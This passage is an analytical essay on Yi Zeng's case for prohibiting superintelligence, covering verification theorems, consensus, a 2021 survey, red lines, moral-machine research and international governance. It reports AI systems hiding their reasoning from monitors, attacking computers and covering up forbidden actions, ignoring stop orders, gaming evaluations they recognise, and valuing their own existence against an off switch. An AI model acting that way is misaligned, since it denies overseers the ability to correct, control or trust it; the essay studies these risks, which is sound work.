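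The pessimists have since tried to close the gap. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, accepts that a verifier may certify one fixed system at one moment, but argues that an AGI would not stay fixed. No algorithm can decide in general whether a safe program will still be safe after it rewrites itself. A second AGI as supervisor doesn't help, because somebody must then verify the supervisor. This is a better argument than the one from 2016, but it also depends heavily on the words "in general", since a designer could forbid the system to alter its output filter and let it rewrite everything else. Gumbau Mezquita would count this as giving up some generality for safety, but the theorem doesn't show how much that loss would matter. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) proves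 a related limit, that no fixed verifier can certify every compliant case beyond a certain complexity, and therefore recommends verification based on proofs.

Gödel's and Turing's results therefore support less than Zeng claims. They rule out a universal safety checker, but not a proof that one carefully built AI is safe. They also apply equally to spreadsheets and phone software, so they aren't a reason to delay superintelligence in particular. His central claim doesn't depend on them, because nobody has yet defined a safe superintelligence, let alone proved that a design meets the definition.

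### Whether scientists could agree without a proof

The 2025 statement would lift its prohibition once there is broad scientific consensus on safety. Zeng says a complete proof of safety may be unobtainable, so if consensus required one, the prohibition might never be lifted. He evidently doesn't think consensus requires a proof, because he wants people to maximise safety and then "move up".

Scientists agree, without having proofs, that certain vaccines and aircraft are safe, because they have trials, an understanding of how these things work, and long records of use. Alfonseca and colleagues similarly observe that no one has proved that opening a phone app will not start a nuclear war, yet everyone is confident that it won't. They doubt that this "practical safety" would extend to superintelligence. The doubt is reasonable, since superintelligence has no record of use, it might behave well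 in a trial because it recognised the trial, and a single failure might leave no chance to try again.

Without proof of safety, experts would need other evidence to reach a consensus. Researchers might, for example, plant hidden goals in a series of increasingly capable models and see whether independent teams could find them all. They might also correctly predict how each of several successive models would fail. None of this would be conclusive, but it could persuade most experts, and Zeng's phrase "safe enough" allows for this kind of evidence.

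Zeng hasn't said how safe is safe enough. "As safe as possible" doesn't settle the question, because the safest design available might still be terrible. *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* holds that anything short of 100% safety is insufficient where human existence is at stake. This position has some force, because a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe each year adds up to almost 10% over a century. But a standard of zero risk would also forbid much of what people do now. Zeng needs a standard between "as safe as possible" and zero risk, stated as a number or at least a comparison.

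### The burden of proof and the question of consciousness

Some critics would say that Zeng has the burden of proof the wrong way round. Nobody proved that electricity or the internet was safe before building it, and "no evidence that it is safe" is not evidence of danger. Zeng and colleagues openly base their red lines on a presumption of distrust in advanced AI. The usual defence is that the burden should depend on the consequences of being wrong. Regulators require drug companies to show that a drug is safe even though it could be withdrawn later, and nobody could withdraw a superintelligence that had escaped control.

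I find only half of this defence in his own work. It should also account for the harm caused by waiting, which Zeng and colleagues set aside. They describe a scenario in which a worldwide halt to AI leads to stagnation, worsening climate change and social collapse, but exclude it because AI would not be the direct cause. That is a legitimate way to limit a paper about red lines, but a lopsided way to decide whether to prohibit something, because deaths for lack of a treatment matter as much as deaths that AI causes directly.

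Another objection is that superintelligence needn't be conscious. Zeng calls it a life-like entity with consciousness, but Alfonseca and colleagues define a superintelligent machine simply as a program that takes in the state of the world and acts on it. Zeng himself thinks today's AI does impressive work without a mind, so he has little reason to think that AI must gain one when it surpasses human performance.

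Most of Zeng's case holds even if a superintelligence is not conscious. An unconscious system with a slightly wrong goal would be just as dangerous as a conscious one, and human raters would have the same trouble judging its answers. The comparison with ants also holds if "see humans as ants" means only that the system gives people no weight. But his particular explanation of why RLHF would fail would no longer hold and, more seriously, systems he classes as tools could not be assumed safe. The 2025 statement concerns superintelligence whether or not it is conscious, so it would cover an unconscious AI that outperformed everyone at everything. A reader who used Zeng's description as the test might consider the same AI safe.

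### Learning by building, and the evidence of late 2026

Engineers mostly learn safety by building things and seeing how they fail, and many AI researchers expect to do the same. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network, has moved in this direction. Smith and colleagues (2025) report in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their team at Google DeepMind gave up ambitious reverse-engineering in favour of solving problems directly and measuring progress by experiment. If knowledge comes from this kind of work, a ban on building might prevent the consensus needed to lift it.

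Zeng can accept most of this, because the 2025 statement does not restrict ordinary AI, and researchers would still have many systems to practise on. It is less clear whether lessons from weaker systems would apply to superintelligence, since studying a model that can't deceive its overseers reveals little about one that can.

On 3 December, Lindsey (2026) announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team had shifted from its long-term attempt to understand models fully to work likely to help within about 18 months. One reason is that misbehaviour may become harder to catch by reading what a model writes, because more of its reasoning goes unwritten. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without spelling out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is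 harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey also mentions AI systems that attacked real people's computers and tried to cover up forbidden actions.

A day earlier, the UK AI Security Institute had published its own findings. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write that "Alignment is not solved" and that developers cannot yet guarantee that their systems will always behave as intended. One example was an incident during the institute's own testing. Its researchers also found that many of the properties that let a monitor catch an AI agent doing something undesirable are weakening, some faster than they had expected. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) adds that the effectiveness and limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood.

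This strongly supports Zeng's claim about present knowledge, because developers who can't guarantee the behaviour of the agents they sell today can hardly guarantee that of a superintelligence. There is some evidence on the other side. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) reports that models may be getting safer, but also harder to monitor. Better behaviour is less reassuring when people can see less of what produces it. Neither trend supports the stronger claim that safety is impossible, and the new internal monitoring tools that Lindsey's team is working on could make models easier to monitor again.

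### Odds, dates and the survey on strong AI

Zeng does not estimate how likely AI is to wipe out humanity. Sanders asked him whether Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, was exaggerating when he put the chance at 10 to 20%. "Well, I should agree," Zeng said, plainly meaning that he shared the concern, and went on to talk about the lack of evidence. Giving no figure is consistent with his view that nobody understands the problem, since that view leaves no good basis for a percentage. But it also makes his warning hard to disprove, and hard to use when weighing the danger against the downsides of delay.

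Zeng mostly cites other people's estimates of when advanced AI will arrive. The red-lines paper refers to "a ticking clock" and cites a survey from a 2010 conference, in which most researchers expected human-level AI before 2050, and a 2019 forecast that dangerous AI might come in 10 to 20 years at the earliest. The closest he comes to his own forecast is saying that it may take decades to give superintelligence a reason to protect humankind. That was less alarming when AGI also seemed decades away. Axios reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in September 2026 that people may come to see GPT-6 Astra as the start of AGI.

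The paper's other source for 2050 is Zeng's own survey. Zeng and Sun (2023), in *Whether We Can and Should Develop Strong AI*, collected 1,032 valid questionnaires in China between May and July 2021. By "strong AI" they meant AGI and superintelligence together. About 29% of the respondents were AI scholars or developers, 27% came from other natural sciences, 5% from the humanities and social sciences, and the rest from other occupations. Sixty-three respondents held honours from Chinese AI and computing bodies.

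| View | All respondents | Respondents with academic honours |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Strong AI poses an existential risk | 68.41% | 72.13% |
| Strong AI should be developed | 77.13% | 79.03% |
| Strong AI can coexist harmoniously with humans | 68.51% or 68.99% | 69.35% |

Zeng and Sun give both figures for the last question in different places. If everyone answered the first two questions, at least 45% of respondents thought both that strong AI threatens human existence and that people should develop it anyway. The most common date chosen for its arrival was 2050, followed by "after 2120". Zeng and Sun's summary misleadingly suggests that around 90% favoured the period after 2120. That figure, 89.08%, includes everyone who chose any date, including "after 2120".

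The results are weak evidence of Chinese opinion in general. The team posted the questionnaire publicly and shared it on WeChat, so people chose whether to take part, and many probably knew someone in the field. They also answered more than a year before ChatGPT was released. Among those with honours, fewer than 5% thought that autonomous AI could reach the human level by 2030, and about a fifth thought it would not get past the level of a fruit fly.

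On 12 March 2023, Zeng and Sun published their conclusion that preventing the development of strong AI would go against the majority's views. This was ten days before the date of the pause letter that Zeng signed, and two and a half years before he backed a prohibition on superintelligence. His positions may be consistent, because a person can want strong AI eventually but want it delayed until it is safe. But the survey question was whether people should develop strong AI, so the results don't show how many of the 77% would have accepted that condition.

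## What he wants done: red lines, moral machines and international rules

Zeng wants strong AI eventually, but not before it is safe. In the meantime, he proposes international rules and red lines, which are things that AI systems or their developers must never do, whatever the benefit. After that, he hopes for a symbiotic society, his name for a future in which humans, other animals and AI live together and adapt to one another.

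### Five red lines from Beijing, four from Zeng

Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and the Chinese computer scientists Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang convened the first of the International Dialogues on AI Safety near Oxford in October 2023. The signatories at the second meeting, in Beijing in March 2024, included Zeng, Geoffrey Hinton and the chief executive of the Chinese AI company Zhipu. They agreed on five red lines and presented them to senior Chinese officials.

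Zeng thought the list needed a theory. In the red-lines paper, Zeng, Guan and colleagues call it "somewhat ad hoc" and start instead from how an AI catastrophe would unfold. They divide it into three phases and propose a way to intervene in each:

1. **Trigger.** Something inside the system, or an action by people or the environment, causes a critical failure. Developers should filter out the likeliest triggers beforehand.
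2. **AI failure.** The system departs from its purpose and starts to harm people. Overseers should notice quickly and contain it.
3. **Escalation.** The harm grows until it threatens human existence. Barriers should lengthen the time between the failure and the catastrophe.

An AI that runs a country's electricity grid might receive a forged order to black out several regions, which a filter could reject. If the AI started cutting power anyway, operators would need an alarm and a way to take over. If they were slow, regional switches outside the AI's control could stop the blackout from spreading to every hospital and water pump.

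The paper derives four red lines from this scheme. AI must not be able to bypass or mislead human oversight. It must not help anyone carry out mass surveillance, manipulation or other actions against masses of people without their consent. It must not change the operating rules of infrastructure or environmental management unless people authorise the change. And it must not independently research technologies that endanger humanity or lack a clear benefit.

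The ban on bypassing oversight comes from the need to contain failures quickly, the ban on mass action from filtering triggers, and the ban on changing infrastructure rules from slowing escalation. Zeng, Guan and colleagues don't derive the research ban from any phase, so that part of their list is as ad hoc as the one they criticise. They do claim that their four lines cover all five from Beijing:

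| Agreed in Beijing: AI must not | Place in the list by Zeng, Guan and colleagues |
| --- | --- |
| Mislead its designers or regulators about crossing red lines | Ban on bypassing oversight |
| Unduly increase its own power | Ban on bypassing oversight, perhaps also ban on changing infrastructure rules |
| Carry out seriously harmful cyberattacks on its own | Ban on changing infrastructure rules |
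| Copy or improve itself without human approval and help | Ban on independent harmful research |
| Substantially help anyone develop weapons of mass destruction | Ban on independent harmful research |
| (no equivalent) | Ban on mass action without consent |

Two of the Beijing red lines are weaker in Zeng's list. The Beijing text forbids AI to help people build weapons, while Zeng's version covers independent research by AI, which would not include a chatbot answering a chemist's questions. The ban on mass action might cover an eventual attack, but hardly the chatbot's help. The Beijing text also requires human approval for any self-improvement, whereas under Zeng's version an AI could arguably improve itself without approval if the result clearly benefited people, for instance by finding cures sooner. The ban on mass action is new, and the paper's example of a person who gains control of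 every self-driving car is a good one.

Zeng, Guan and colleagues admit several gaps in their paper. It requires people to keep control of "critical decisions" but has no working definition of these, except that they include decisions about infrastructure, mass action and research. A definition matters because individually minor decisions can add up, as when a million loan approvals together determine whether a bank survives. Societies also consent to some mass actions, and Zeng and his colleagues have yet to clarify when democratic approval is enough and when each person must agree. They concede that an AI could influence millions of people through social media while obeying every rule of the internet, and that nobody has specified which technologies fail to benefit humanity.

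The wording on oversight is also a problem, because it says that AI must not "possess the capability" to bypass or mislead it. In tests by Zeng's own institute, some models ignored every order to stop. Participants at the Shanghai meeting of IDAIS in July 2025 concluded that some systems already have the ability and the propensity to undermine their creators' control. Taken literally, the rule would therefore take much of today's AI out of use. If it covers only what a system does, someone has to detect each violation. The Shanghai statement calls for red lines that outsiders can verify, with an international body to coordinate the checks. This is probably the right direction, but most of the technical work remains to be done.

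### Teaching a machine to care

Zeng doubts that red lines, which restrain a machine from outside, will be enough for a superintelligence. In the China Daily excerpts he says risks can be minimised only when AI goes from complying with ethics to having a morality of its own.

*Super Co-alignment of Human and AI for Sustainable Symbiotic Society* (Zeng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of how this might happen. It draws on the philosopher Patricia Churchland's view that human morality grew out of mammals' care for their offspring, which later extended to mates, kin and groups. Zeng and his co-authors infer that a moral AI needs the abilities that made this possible. It first needs a sense of its own body and of the effects of its actions, then the ability to tell itself from others and work out what they think, and then empathy, so that another's suffering matters to it.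 They expect altruism and moral intuition to follow, then moral reasoning.

They also make a philosophical argument that starts from the Ming-dynasty thinker Wang Yangming. They say an untrained AI is neither good nor evil, and training on human data puts both into it. Training with human feedback is then meant to make it know one from the other. But they argue that knowing requires understanding, understanding requires thinking, and thinking requires a self, for which they cite Descartes' "I think, therefore I am". The last step is weak because Descartes' argument, if it works, shows only that whatever thinks must exist, not that it needs a *sense* of itself, which is what they want to build.

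Zeng, Zhao and colleagues would keep external control over AI. People would make the final decision, and overseers would use interpretable tools to find and correct misaligned values. Oversight is meant to set firm limits, and empathy is meant to give the machine a reason to care about them. The team insists on starting early, while AI is still controllable, and compares the process to teaching a child.

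Humans have to change as well. Under the proposed principles, people should respect life, respect the privacy of AI and adapt their laws, while AI must ensure safety, practise altruism and avoid misunderstanding humans. The project fails if either side fails to do its part. Once AI reaches AGI or superintelligence, humans and AI would revise these values together. The authors call the principles "very initial" and say there would be no guarantee of harmony.

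### What his laboratory has built

His group has worked on the early steps for years. Zeng's lecture slides list a mirror test for robots, published in *Cognitive Computation*. Three identical-looking robots made random movements in front of a mirror at the same time. Each had already learned how its own movements normally looked, and all three identified their own reflections by finding the one that moved as expected.

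This is a neat result, because no one could have told the robots apart by appearance alone. But each robot only matched its commands to a picture. It had no stake in what happened to the body in the mirror, and the task didn't require one.

A later experiment gets closer to altruism. In *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025), Haibo Tong and other members of the group adapted a Chinese story in which the boy Sima Guang smashes a water vat to save a drowning child. A simulated agent has its own goal and can also rescue another agent, but doing so means breaking something. Before acting, it imagines the consequences for itself and, by putting itself in the other agent's place, for that agent. Zeng, Zhao and colleagues report that agents in this line of work put others first when interests conflicted, and call this an initial demonstration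 of moral intuition.

This work is still very far from a benevolent superintelligence. The simulated world is so small that its designers can decide in advance what counts as harm and who needs rescuing, which are the hard parts of morality in the real world. The agent is also no smarter than the people checking it. And an agent that only received points for each rescue might behave the same way, so good behaviour alone wouldn't reveal whether it cared. Zeng's slides fairly describe the group's altruistic behaviour as "very initial".

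### What could go wrong with a moral machine

A machine with a self may come to want things for itself. Zeng, Zhao and colleagues expect AGI and superintelligence to ask for rights, including privacy, dignity and continued existence, and they see no reason why such a system would keep to conventional human values. A right to exist is hard to reconcile with an off switch, and a machine that valued its existence would have a motive to keep people away from the switch. The team also lists fear and anxiety about separation and exclusion among the evolutionary roots of mammalian morality. These feelings make a puppy loyal, but they might have a different effect on a superintelligence that faced replacement by a newer model.

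The authors acknowledge that an AI could also use its understanding of other minds to deceive people and escape oversight, so they propose combining empathy with rules and human supervision. But they argue that human supervision will fail against a superintelligence. Its safety would then depend almost entirely on whether it retained its early lessons.

Even lasting empathy might lead an AI to do harm. Zeng and his colleagues want machines to follow the golden rule, treating others as they would like to be treated themselves. The rule works tolerably among people because they want similar things. An AI that wouldn't mind being paused for a year or having its memory edited could apply the rule in good faith and do terrible harm. To avoid this, it would have to learn what humans in particular want, which is the original alignment problem.

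Zeng, Guan and colleagues openly say that red lines presume distrust of advanced AI, while symbiosis presumes trust. They consider the two complementary, with red lines as a fail-safe in case the machine's internal morality breaks down. That is reasonable in principle, since people who trust a pilot still want a second one in the cockpit, but some of the details conflict. The ban on bypassing oversight needs transparency, yet an AI with a right to privacy could refuse to let anyone read its thoughts. The red-lines paper forbids AI to change the rules of vital systems without authorisation, while the co-alignment paper calls for AI that can autonomously reconstruct its own safety boundaries. Zeng would have to say which takes precedence, and for the foreseeable future it should surely be the red line.

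Zeng's own laboratory adds to this tension. He says superintelligence differs from AGI partly in having a mind of its own, and his group studies how to give machines a self. On one slide, he warns that self-evolving AI might change its goals or learn to cheat humans without their noticing, and also presents his team's work on neural networks that evolve their own wiring. None of these systems is dangerous, and the 2025 statement doesn't forbid them. He can also argue that morality should come before capability, so somebody has to start working on it while machines are weak. But other people could use the same methods without the moral aims, and if the work succeeded, AI would no longer be the tool he now thinks it should remain.

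### Krueger's darker view

David Krueger raised the most serious doubt on the Sanders panel without relying on any theory of machine selves. In Pekingnology's transcript, he points to the species that humans have driven extinct while pursuing their own projects. He thinks that with present technology, people would most likely lose their relevance, then their power, and finally the basic resources they need to live.

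Zeng answered that he hoped people would treat other animals more kindly and so teach AI altruism. But he added that the current design of AI may be wrong for society, and that building an altruistic AI would require a scientific breakthrough.

The two men are closer than this exchange suggests. Krueger answered that the future isn't written and could be really great with AI, but that society needs more time. Zeng was describing what might be possible after a breakthrough, while Krueger was describing what to expect without one. They differ over what people should rely on, and Krueger's position is the stronger one. Krueger guessed that superintelligence might take about five years and would be surprised if it took twenty. According to Zeng's own slides, human minds change much more slowly than self-evolving AI. A few years of kindness to animals would also add very little to the centuries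 of human writing from which AI learns. Zeng's remedy therefore needs a long delay, so the prohibition he signed matters more to his plan than his hopeful tone implies.

### Who would make the rules

In his July 2023 briefing to the Security Council, *AI for the good of international peace and security*, Zeng said that AI should never directly make decisions that lead to the destruction of human life, and that humans should always make, and be responsible for, the final decision to use nuclear weapons. He asked states to stop AI-enabled weapons from spreading, and suggested that the Council set up a working group on AI, peace and security. He reasoned that experts agree more easily than diplomats and could then advise the member states. Such a group would be useful but weak, because any of the five permanent members could still veto action by the Council.

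He also wanted the UN to be central to a global framework for AI. According to Yenching Academy's account of his lecture in November 2025, he regards it as the only legitimate institution in which all countries have equitable representation. He recognises that it is inefficient and short of money, and wants it to coordinate other efforts, not replace them. He told the students that global AI governance is "at risk of failure", and advised countries to agree on specific solutions, such as technical standards for privacy, instead of pursuing a single model of governance. By February 2026 he was asking for an "efficient and effective international institution" to coordinate governance and ensure safety. He welcomed the scientific panel and the global dialogue that the UN had set up in August 2025, but did not say whether the institution he proposed could inspect a laboratory or stop a training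 run.

### The objections from Washington

The panel drew criticism in Washington partly because Zeng and Xue Lan were on it. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that the real threat to AI safety was letting any nation other than the United States set the global standard. The Washington Post headlined its editorial "Bernie Sanders's AI cooperation fantasy is dangerous" and noted that the two Chinese academics had argued for UN involvement in creating guardrails. That fits Zeng's general position. On the panel, though, Xue called international efforts, including the UN's, fragmented and less effective than they should be.

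The Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders can't and won't stop AI development, and that's good* supports such objections by arguing that powerful countries tend to set the safety rules, so a country that gave up its lead in AI would also give up its influence over how others use it. It adds that an American slowdown would hurt the United States and that other countries would not reciprocate.

Xue's remarks partly answer this. Axios' *Sanders splits with Washington on AI arms race with China* (2026) quotes his suggestion of "safe zones" in which the US and China could cooperate on safety. Tsinghua's own transcript, I-AIIG's *Strengthening AI Governance and International Cooperation to Address Global Challenges* (2026), includes his reason, that if one country isn't safe, nobody is. He proposed joint work on safety standards and emergency protocols. He also rejected the idea of a US–China race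 because companies from other countries might overtake both, but this is a poor argument, since additional competitors wouldn't mean the two countries weren't racing.

Zeng says that a country might build the first superintelligence alone but could not make it safe for all humanity without help from others. He told Sanders that the world needs independent scientists who speak "from the perspective of science, not from the perspective of benefit", and concrete measures rather than more consensus. On reciprocity, Max Tegmark pointed out that Reagan and Gorbachev did not deeply trust each other, but each knew that the other did not want to die.

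That works if both governments believe that superintelligence would escape its makers' control. A government that expected to control it would still have a reason to cheat, and neither Zeng nor Xue told the panel how Washington would detect the cheating. The IDAIS statement that both had signed in Venice in September 2024 gave a better answer, calling for research into ways to verify safety claims by developers and states.

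Events have since moved a little toward what Zeng wants. In May, Bernie Sanders's Senate office published *Sanders Statement on Upcoming U.S.-China AI Talks*, which urged Trump and Xi to let top scientists develop "AI redlines". After the two presidents met in November, Trump spoke of "joint guardrails", and Bessent himself said they had agreed that humans should stay involved in military decisions. As jacquesthibs notes, China's record of the meeting is short and adds little detail. Keeping humans involved is also weaker than giving them the final say, which Zeng asked for in 2023. Still, this is the kind of narrow agreement between rivals, on one specific danger, that he had recommended to the students.

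### Has he hardened?

Zeng's stated position on restricting AI appears to have changed. In the June 2023 essay, he wrote that controlling the risks of AI was not meant to hinder its development. In the red-lines paper, which cites work from as late as May 2024, he and his co-authors report other researchers' view that proposals to give up a technology are "historically unfeasible" and that specific red lines are a better course. In October 2025, he signed a call to prohibit superintelligence.

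The change is smaller than it looks. The prohibition has conditions for lifting it, so it wouldn't permanently rule out superintelligence, let alone AI. It also wasn't the first ban he had supported. IDAIS describes the Beijing statement of March 2024 as a call to prohibit the *development* of systems that can autonomously copy or improve themselves, seek power or deceive their creators. Any true superintelligence could do all of these. The red-lines paper, too, lists delaying a possible AI "singularity" as one advantage of restricting research. And by signing the pause letter in 2023, he had already supported an actual stop.

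In 2024 Zeng wanted to forbid particular abilities and actions, but in 2025 he backed a ban on superintelligence itself until people know how to make it safe. The later ban is easier to explain to the public and probably harder to enforce, because inspectors can test whether a model copies itself but have no agreed test for superintelligence.

His language about ordinary AI has also become stricter. In 2023 he told the Security Council to use generative AI as an assistant but never to let it replace human decisions. In July 2026, Guancha quoted him as saying that since no AI can be completely safe, people should never use it to help them decide. He can't have meant this quite literally, because in the same report he accepts AI as a tool to assist people. But he warned that a social disaster would begin with AI agents if people lost control of their own actions, and that they lose control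 when they choose to give up their responsibility.
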